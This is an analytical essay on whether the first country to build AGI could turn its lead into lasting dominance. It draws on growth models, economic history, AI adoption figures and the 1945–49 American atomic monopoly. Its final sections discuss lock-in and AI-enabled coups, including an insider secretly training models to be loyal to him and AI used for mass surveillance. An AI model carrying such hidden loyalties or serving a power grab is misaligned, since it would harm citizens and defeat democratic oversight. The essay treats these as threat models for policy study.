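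These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Nobody has measured how strongly usage and quality affect each other, so he let each effect take any value from 0 to 1. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25. The usage gap shrinks by at most 36 percent a year in his ranges, so the quality gap would then have to halve about every year for the lead to fade. His ranges therefore make a growing lead likely before any evidence is considered. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, through which Davidson expects followers to benefit most.

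The results on what a follower can do depend less on how often a lead grows. Sytsma tested what happens when the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of such cases with one. An economic lead that grows slowly gives rivals time to break it, and they would have a strong reason to try.

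### How earlier powers rose

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks it is a mistake to focus on who invents AGI first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy over several decades, whether or not they invented them. These technologies keep improving and find uses in many industries. Ding rejects the common theory that a country rises by inventing and dominating a fast-growing new industry. He thinks countries need many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry more than a few brilliant inventors.

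Britain in the first industrial revolution is one of Ding's main cases. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, that the real driver was the gradual spread of iron machine-making and mechanization across the British economy. Histories of the period often concentrate instead on cotton textiles, a new industry that grew faster. Britain's rivals had many of the same inventions, but Britain used them on a larger scale.

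The second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, is a harder test because Germany was ahead in some of the most advanced science. German companies dominated synthetic dyes, the high technology of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes its rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread across industries, and to an education system that trained many mechanical engineers to common standards. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not spread computers through its economy as widely as the United States did.

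The car industry fits the pattern too. According to *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, French and German engineers had an early lead in cars. But Europe had few suitable roads, and companies such as Daimler built less than one vehicle per worker, so the European car remained a niche product. American manufacturers later turned cars into a mass product.

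The cases are persuasive about technologies of that kind, but the cases are few and come from periods of slow growth. If one country grows one percentage point faster than another, its relative size takes about 70 years to double. Over a period that long, a rival has time to copy any single invention, so schools and standards matter more. If one country grows 30 percent a year and the other grows 3 percent, the doubling takes about three years. We can't tell from Ding's history who would win a contest that short, because there has never been one.

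### Whether AGI could do the adopting

Sprinters reply more directly that AGI would itself be a skilled worker, so it could help companies adopt it. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity partly because someone had to redesign them and retrain the workers. AGI could study how a company operates, rewrite its software and train its staff. When a better model came out, the company could switch to it in an afternoon. In Ding's terms, a country could use AGI to supply the engineers whose scarcity held back earlier technologies.

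If AGI can do everything its definition includes, this reply is right about much of the delay, but some causes of delay have little to do with skill. A hospital may have an AI that diagnoses better than its doctors and still have to wait for a regulator's approval and an insurer's agreement on who pays for mistakes. Managers may refuse to give an AI control of the accounts, which is reasonable if they can't tell whether it is reliable.

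The Coefficient Giving note assumes that a business automates a task only once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. If an AI bookkeeper needs $10 of computing power to do an hour of a person's work, it replaces a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour but not one who earns $5. Rich countries would therefore tend to automate first, which gives the United States an early advantage over China. This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper.

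Supporters of all-out investment rarely mention that if AGI makes adoption easy, it does so for every country that has it. A country whose AI is six months behind would no longer need a generation of engineers to catch up in its factories. AI that makes its own adoption easy therefore strengthens the case for being first only if the leader can make its lead last by keeping other countries from getting similar AI.

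### Adoption in 2026

Today's AI is not AGI, and people still have to do most of the work of adopting it. The share of American firms that report using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031. The figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a business where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot may count the same as one that has automated its warehouse.

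Large companies have adopted AI faster but gained less from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating earnings was unchanged at 37 percent. Some of the benefit may come later, since companies often pay to reorganize before they gain from it. The survey is still some evidence against the view that better AI automatically turns into wealth, because agents are the products that most resemble an AI worker.

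This evidence shows that economic gains have not yet kept up with improvements in AI models, and that a country with the best AI today has a lot of work to do before the rest of its economy benefits. Supporters of all-out investment can fairly answer that it doesn't test what would happen after AGI.

China's State Council set national targets for AI adoption in its AI+ Initiative of August 2025. The initiative aims for new AI-enabled devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 the government wants AI to have transformed the whole economy and society. Kyle Chan, quoted in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026), describes China as running "a different kind of race". The penetration targets are hard to compare with the American figures because they mix consumer devices with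 business software, and a phone with a rarely used assistant could count towards them.

It is unclear whether China would win that race. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the US Senate that China looked far less impressive when judged by its capacity to spread technology than by its capacity to invent it. But China also has an enormous manufacturing sector where it could put robots to work. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether a country could lose the race to AGI but still gain industrial dominance. If so, reaching AGI first would not guarantee economic dominance.

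### The marathoners' strategy

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. It expects a "diffusion marathon" and proposes a national strategy for it, whereas national security circles expect a sprint of a few years towards a single AGI capability. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding also expects the contest to last decades. His historical cases suggest spending money on training large numbers of people to apply AI in ordinary industries, and on helping companies that would never build a model themselves.

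Some people who see AI competition as a marathon still consider the frontier important. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and another to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) adds that a country should measure its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that adopts AI a little later but avoids a failure in its power grid or banking system could come out ahead.

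The think tank CNAS lists faster growth and greater productive capacity among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power, but a state would still have to convert the technology into wealth and influence. CNAS recommends that Washington balance near-term and long-term bets on AI. This is sensible because nobody knows whether the gains will come from a sudden takeoff or from decades of adoption.

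Some spending helps a country both keep a lead in AI and spread AI through its economy. New power plants and data centers can be used to train a frontier model this year and to run AI for hospitals and factories later. But the two goals conflict over who gets access to the models. A government that wants to keep its lead has reason to hold back the best models and limit sales abroad. For its economy to benefit, it has to make those models available to thousands of companies, where rivals can study them. To become economically dominant through AGI, a country would have to spread it quickly at home while keeping it from other countries.

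## What the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 achieved

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This is the closest any country has come to having a decisive technology to itself, so both sides of the AGI debate use it. Dan Wang points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson, that American power can impose rules on a dangerous technology. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute thinks the race to build the bomb mattered a great deal during the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. He finds it less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War.

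### How many bombs there were

The American arsenal was very small for most of the monopoly. This table compares the official count, which the Department of Energy released in the 1990s, with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, from a standard collection of historical statistics.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total explosive power (megatons) | Bombs (Gartner) |
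|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

On either count, the arsenal grew quickly only towards the end of the monopoly. In September 1945, air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By the official figures, the country did not reach 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

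Few of these bombs were ready to use. In the spring of 1947, the country probably had enough parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. A year later, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), it took 39 men more than two days to put one bomb together, and only about 30 bombers could carry one. Mass production of bombs did not begin until March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

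The armed forces did not have custody of the weapons, which belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the Strategic Air Command in late 1948, later recalled that "the military services didn't own a single one". The military history site Weapons and Warfare, which quotes the remark, reports that by January 1949 he had more than 120 aircraft that could deliver atomic bombs but only six teams to assemble the bombs. That month he ordered his crews to stage a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. By his account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned.

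The monopoly also made it easier for the United States to accept cuts in military spending. The country's planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, with plans to cut the next year's to $15 billion, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), an article in a West Point journal.

Secrecy hid how weak the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that set up the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of his speech. A small arsenal can give leverage if the other side believes it is large, but the Soviet Union did not act intimidated in the first years of the monopoly.

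### Bargaining with the bomb

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with. When the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. The conference broke up without agreement. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a history of the Soviet nuclear program, David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious about using force, but that it also made him less willing to compromise, because he feared concessions would look like weakness. Truman later claimed that his ultimatum had driven Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946, but historians have found no record of one.

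The United States also tried to exchange its monopoly for a permanent system of control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect all countries for secret work. It would punish violators, and no country could use a veto to protect itself. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

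The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All countries would first sign a ban and destroy their bombs within three months, and would discuss controls afterwards. Each side's proposal put the greater risk on the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have disarmed under the Soviet plan with no way to check whether Moscow was secretly building a bomb. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two of its few bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going any further.

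Historians disagree about whether Washington expected Moscow to accept its offer. Holloway doubts that a better offer would have changed the outcome, because Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. He had ordered an all-out effort within two weeks of the attack on Hiroshima.

In 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs in the world, it proposed the Baruch Plan, but Stalin refused because he expected to catch up. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness proposes a somewhat similar deal with China over AGI. Once it is clear that America will win decisively, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the technology. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to agree because it would know that it could not win. His deal therefore requires a lead that China considers impossible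 to close, and a lead of a few months over a country with its own chips and engineers might not be enough.

### The Berlin blockade

On 24 June 1948, the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. McCauley writes in *Cold War 1949–1953* that Stalin wanted control of the whole city and that his advisers had not foreseen that the Western powers could supply their sectors by air. The Truman Library Institute puts Soviet strength in the region at more than 250,000 troops, far more than the Western garrisons had.

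In July 1948 Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but none of those he sent had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. American and British planes kept West Berlin supplied for almost eleven months, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the blockade, but it may have limited how far he went. Soviet pilots harassed the transport planes but made no serious effort to shoot them down, which would have risked war with the only nuclear power. Even if the United States had had no bomb, the Soviet Union would have had good reason to avoid a war, because it had lost more than 20 million people in one that had ended three years earlier.

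Strategists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to stop an opponent from doing something, from compellence, a threat meant to make an opponent act or give something up. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, classify the American nuclear threat over Berlin as deterrence. The distinction matters because the sprinters promise much more than the ability to hold what a country already has. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear superiority helps when a country with weak conventional forces is under pressure from a rival with far weaker nuclear forces, a position much like the American one in Berlin. Even then, superiority does not usually make such countries bold, and they tend to threaten escalation as a last resort.

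### Why Washington did not attack first

A country starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be more dangerous later. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American officials took the idea more seriously than people later remembered. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also argued for threatening war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy.

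The military case for such a war was poor. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the bombs would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Red Army from advancing quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. An atomic attack would therefore have started a long land war, and the United States had already sent most of its soldiers home.

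A smaller attack on the Soviet bomb project was not practical either, because American intelligence did not know where all the plants were or how far the work had advanced. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA circulated an estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The United States had little reason to start a war immediately if it expected its monopoly to last about four more years.

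Many officials also thought a surprise attack was wrong, or that the public would never support it. In September 1950, the air force suspended the head of the Air War College after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Supporters of a sprint are right that Washington chose restraint, but that choice was fairly easy because an attack looked likely to fail. It is not strong evidence of how a government would act if it believed it could disarm its rival with little loss to itself.

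### The Soviet test and the spies

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki design in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information from the laboratory.

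Holloway estimates that without the spies, the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that view, espionage brought the test forward by two or three years at most. It saved Soviet scientists from mistakes but could not give them material for the bomb's core. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and a shortage of uranium delayed them for years. They also had their own design for a lighter, more powerful bomb, which they tested in 1951.

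The hydrogen bomb followed a similar pattern. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. Being first gave the United States a lead of three or four years with each weapon. That is very long by current AI standards, and longer than the one to two years Anthropic hopes for.

The United States kept atomic secrets even from its ally Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

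### What statistics show about nuclear threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 to measure how much nuclear weapons help in a dispute. They counted a threat as successful if the target met the demand before the challenger had to use military force, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book. Nuclear-armed states made 50 of the threats and succeeded with ten, or 20 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that states without nuclear weapons succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. With only 50 cases, the underlying success rate for nuclear states could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percent. The results therefore show no sign of a large benefit from nuclear weapons, though they do not prove that the weapons make threats less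 effective.

Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the result to how much a country would lose by carrying out a nuclear threat. A country that wants a province gains little by making it uninhabitable. It could threaten the other side's capital instead, but a nuclear attack to gain territory might bring sanctions, isolation and even military intervention. A country making a demand has also been living without what it wants, so opponents doubt that it would accept such consequences to get it.

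In the same issue of *International Organization*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached a very different conclusion. He argues that the state with more nuclear weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war. It can therefore run a greater risk of war in a crisis, which makes its opponent more likely to back down. Kroenig tested this on 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises and found that the state with more weapons was more likely to win.

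Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that by the original dataset's coding, the stronger nuclear power won only ten of the 20 crises, and that several of those wins were deterrence successes. Kroenig argued that something must be wrong with the data in Sechser and Fuhrmann's own study, because some of its results imply that military weakness makes threats more effective. Such results could arise if weak states made threats only when their chances of success were unusually good, but Kroenig says that Sechser and Fuhrmann's tests rule this out.

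Neither study helps much in judging the American monopoly. The earliest of Kroenig's 20 crises is the Korean War, which began after the monopoly had ended. Most of the 50 threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and Downes and Glaser could find a nuclear threat in only six. A 2009 study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal is more relevant because it compared crises in which only one side had the bomb with crises in which both did. According to Downes and Glaser, it found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to prevail, but that the advantage shrank or vanished when its opponent also had nuclear weapons. However, a state can prevail in a crisis without compelling its opponent to do anything.

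Downes and Glaser counted only cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use nuclear weapons. They found ten since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded. The United States made the first threat, against Japan in August 1945, and they list no others until 1956. By their count, the United States never backed a demand on the Soviet Union with a nuclear threat during its monopoly, so nobody knows whether doing so would have worked.

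They also argue that a nuclear threat can work when it comes as a shock, because the target has not taken it into account. A country that enters a crisis knowing its opponent has a larger arsenal has usually already decided that the issue is worth the risk, so having the larger arsenal does not predict who will win. Their example of a successful threat is Japan in 1945, although Japan was already losing the war and the Soviet Union attacked it three days after Hiroshima. If the theory applies to AGI, a country might get more leverage from a capability it reveals suddenly than from a lead everyone has watched for years. The effect would probably be brief, since the next opponent would be prepared.

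### Two readings of the monopoly

While the United States had the only atomic bombs, Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. Critics of racing can argue that if sole possession of the most destructive weapon in history did not bring domination, a lead in AI probably won't either.

Supporters of a sprint can reply that America had too few bombs during the monopoly to dominate anyone, and that it had close to 300 only in 1950, a year after the monopoly ended. This is a good reply, but it also weakens their case, because the United States needed about four years to build a large, usable force, and the Soviet Union needed about the same time to copy the bomb. A leader in AGI would have to convert its lead into weapons or wealth faster than its rival could catch up.

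They also reply that American strength did eventually bring nuclear weapons under some control. Aschenbrenner's model for AGI is the non-proliferation regime, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. He describes it as "ultimately underwritten by American military power" and as the only approach shown to work.

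The regime has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. American power was part of the reason. Washington protected allies such as West Germany so that they did not need their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret work on nuclear weapons.

But the monopoly did not produce this regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, nineteen years after the Soviet test, when five countries already had the bomb. The United States drafted it with the Soviet Union, which also wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty restrained smaller states but did not limit the Soviet arsenal. The Baruch Plan, Washington's attempt to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb at all, failed. The precedent therefore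 supports an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI from everyone else. It gives much less support to Aschenbrenner's hope that an American lead would make China accept American terms.

### Where the analogy fails

The owner of an atomic bomb can only explode it or threaten to. AGI could design products, find flaws in an enemy's software and run factories every day without crossing any line as clear as the one against using nuclear weapons. Its owner could also offer access to it or threaten to withhold access. That threat is believable because carrying it out would do the owner little harm, so the poor record of nuclear blackmail is weak evidence about the leverage AGI would give.

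Unlike atomic bombs, AI already helps to develop its successors. If that help becomes strong enough, a monopoly in AGI could last longer than the atomic one. An article on AI and deterrence from the Lowy Institute treats the winner's monopoly as practically endless and therefore argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence no longer applies. The evidence from 2026 does not establish the article's assumptions that the lead would grow and that nobody could copy the technology.

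The American government also owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so Truman could decide whether to threaten, share or hold back. AGI is different because private companies are building it, and they sell access to their models and compete for the same staff. If one of them reached AGI first, its managers might know before the president did, and Washington would need their cooperation, or legal power over them, before it could use the lead.

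AI companies would also find their secrets harder to protect than the Manhattan Project did. Its scientists worked behind fences in remote places, under wartime censorship, and spies still obtained the bomb's design. The Soviet Union then needed four more years to build a bomb, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. A country that stole the weights of an AGI could start running it as soon as it had enough chips.

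## What could make the winner's dominance permanent

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, and no leading power has ever kept its position for good. Anyone who expects the first country with AGI to dominate permanently has to explain what would be different this time. "Permanent dominance" can mean any of three things:

1. The winner stays the strongest country.
2. The winner prevents other countries from catching up.
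3. The winner's institutions or values become fixed, so that nobody changes them later, including its own citizens.

A country's lasting lead, its control over rivals and the permanent fixing of values can each occur without the others. A country could stay the strongest for centuries just by growing as fast as everyone else, while its rivals kept their nuclear weapons and ran their own affairs. It could also stop all other countries from building advanced AI and then elect a government that dropped the policy. Values could become fixed without any single winner if several dictators each used AI to secure their own rule.

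### How AGI could fix a set of values

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that lock-in is possible. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it does not assume superintelligence. It argues that an institution could then pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The institution would first need a record of its goals detailed enough to settle cases its founders never imagined. Writing is too limited for this, since nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a moral problem that a new technology creates. But the founders could spend a long time explaining their views to an AI, store the AI, and let later generations consult it.

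Digital information can last almost indefinitely without errors. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a given year. If the institution keeps three copies and resets them all to the majority value once a year, it loses the bit only when at least two copies flip in the same year, a chance of about three in a million. With eleven copies, the chance is about one in two quadrillion. This assumes the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

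The institution would also need loyal staff. People always have other desires, such as survival and status, but an AI might pursue only the goals it was given. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and even a loyal AI might change its values as it learned. The institution could guard against this by starting a fresh copy of the original AI for every important decision, or by having many copies with slightly different experiences vote. At the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might change the AI's values, which would end progress in philosophy.

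Finally, the institution would have to keep anyone outside it from becoming strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues consider how much surveillance this would take. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips rented for about $10 an hour and probably provided at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, having an AI watch each of the world's eight billion people full-time would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade. At the slower rate, the cost would drop to 1 percent of today's world output in about 36 years, and at the faster rate in about 11. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or a rival power of similar strength.

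Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about storing goals and defending the institution than about keeping AI loyal. They claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

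*AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or one that most of the world's powers have agreed to create. It therefore cannot show that the first country to build AGI would reach that position, which is the larger problem for deciding whether to sprint.

The argument for a sprint does not require dominance to last millions of years, however, because a century of tyranny would be bad enough. An order with a 0.7 percent chance of collapsing each year has about an even chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be 10,000 times smaller. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that a dominant power might first make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to secure the next few hundred years.

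### Rule without human enforcers

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Communist hard-liners who had seized power in Moscow gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence would free a dictator from this danger. Robot soldiers and police would obey him perfectly, and AI would check every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Anthropic's *2028* paper makes the same point about human enforcers.

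In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, but that an AI-enabled autocracy would have none. He also imagines AI that reads all the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. Personal AI agents could get to know people over years and shape their opinions, so that fewer would want to rebel.

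This is the most convincing part of the case for permanence, because it requires only obedient AI of roughly human ability. The ruler would still depend on the engineers who trained and maintained the machines. A single software flaw could also disable an entire robot army, while a mutiny among human soldiers has to spread from unit to unit. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need.

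A dictator could benefit from AGI without winning the race. If China got obedient robot police two years after the United States did, the Communist Party could still use them to stay in power. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China and in autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. An American victory would prevent this only if the United States kept the technology from every dictatorship, which is much harder than being first. Amodei's worst case, a global totalitarian dictatorship, requires an autocracy to have both obedient AI and a large enough lead to overpower every other country.

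### What ended earlier dominance

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argues that leading powers tend to take on more military commitments than their economies can support. Philip II's Spain, for example, repeatedly defaulted on its debts while fighting wars across Europe. AGI would make such overextension less likely, because robot soldiers would not need pensions and an economy growing at 30 percent a year could pay for many of them.

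A country that can win a war may still be unable to control the loser afterwards. Mateusz, who wrote a critique of racing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact, though he admits that outsiders have little to gain there. His examples show that a stronger country can fail when it is unwilling to do serious moral wrong, but they are poor evidence of what a dictator with robot police could do.

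Britain lost its industrial lead mainly because its technology spread. It had forbidden skilled textile workers to emigrate and banned exports of textile machinery, but Samuel Slater left in 1789 with the designs in his memory and soon had a cotton mill running in Rhode Island. By 1913 the United States made 32 percent of the world's manufactured goods and Britain 14 percent, according to Kennedy's book. AGI does not remove this cause of decline and may make it worse, because a thief can copy a model's weights much faster than Slater could rebuild a mill.

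Of the things that can end a ruler's or regime's dominance, succession is the one AGI could remove most completely. When Alexander the Great died, his generals fought over his empire and divided it. A stored AI does not age, and better medicine might keep a human ruler alive much longer. It is unclear how much difference this would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if he did not age. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. Both could be right if most dictators fall long before old age but the most durable regimes change when a new leader takes over.

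New technology also changes what people value, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. An intelligence explosion would bring many inventions quickly, so the first years after AGI might be unusually unstable. Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of change to matter less once one coalition is so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it, but they again assume dominance from the start. AGI could protect a regime from its own soldiers and from the death of its leader, but the main threat to the winner's position as the strongest country would be other countries with similar AI.

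### Whether a democracy would hold its rivals down

To stay ahead permanently, the winner would probably have to stop its rivals from building the same technology before they caught up. Mateusz doubts that the United States would do this, because it did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to preserve its advantage. He considers a milder option, a cyberattack on China's AI program, but notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare. Much of that work was gathering intelligence and arranging the right conditions for the attack, which would be harder to automate than writing code. China also has more and better-educated technical staff than Iran.

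Mateusz concludes that racing to gain an advantage over China is pointless if the United States is unwilling to use the strategies that powerful AI offers. American history is more mixed than he suggests. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and it bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States also held back after 1945 in large part because an attack was unlikely to succeed. A democracy might therefore use force against a rival's AI program if AGI had removed the danger of retaliation, but would probably hold back otherwise.

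Coercion would also have to continue for as long as the dominance was supposed to last. If each new presidential term brought a 10 percent chance that the government would abandon the policy, the policy would have only a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten terms, or forty years. Automated enforcement that no later government could switch off would solve this problem, but it would make the country less democratic by taking one of its most important decisions away from voters.

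Contrary to Mateusz's conclusion, an advantage could still be worth something to the United States even if it would never use that advantage to coerce anyone. As long as the United States had AGI by the time China did, China could not use a monopoly against it. This defensive benefit would come from staying level or slightly ahead. It would not keep China from catching up, so it cannot justify a sprint as a route to permanent dominance.

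### Who would hold the power

The people who controlled a country's AGI might use it against everyone else in that country. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a premise held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a great power. They argue that if this is true, whichever company, project leader or security agency controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. A race would increase the danger, because the project would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input.

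*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and the models would keep that loyalty when the army adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup against people who had nothing comparable. A crash program that put the country's best researchers and chips in one secret project would make the third easier.

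Katzke and Futerman suspect that democracy may be incompatible with superintelligence. Powerful technology does not always undermine democracy. American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons for eighty years without gaining the power to overrule Congress. However, a president cannot use a nuclear weapon to arrest a senator or replace officials who refuse to break the law, and AGI could help with both.

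Katzke and Futerman want AI to follow constitutional principles even when its operators order otherwise, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Such an AI would hold back on principle, as the troops in Moscow did. A government could also require several institutions to approve the most dangerous uses. But engineers would have to build and test these safeguards before the AI became powerful, and a sprint would leave less time for that.

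Amodei shares some of this concern. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second. He worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a government could use them to get around the safeguards that keep its army and spies from turning on its own people. He also lists AI companies, which he says is awkward to admit as the head of one.

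### Whether democratic lock-in would be acceptable

Suppose none of this went wrong and a democratic United States could make its dominance permanent. Mateusz uses the term "beneficial US hegemony thesis" for the view that this would be good, and complains that advocates of racing usually assume it without argument.

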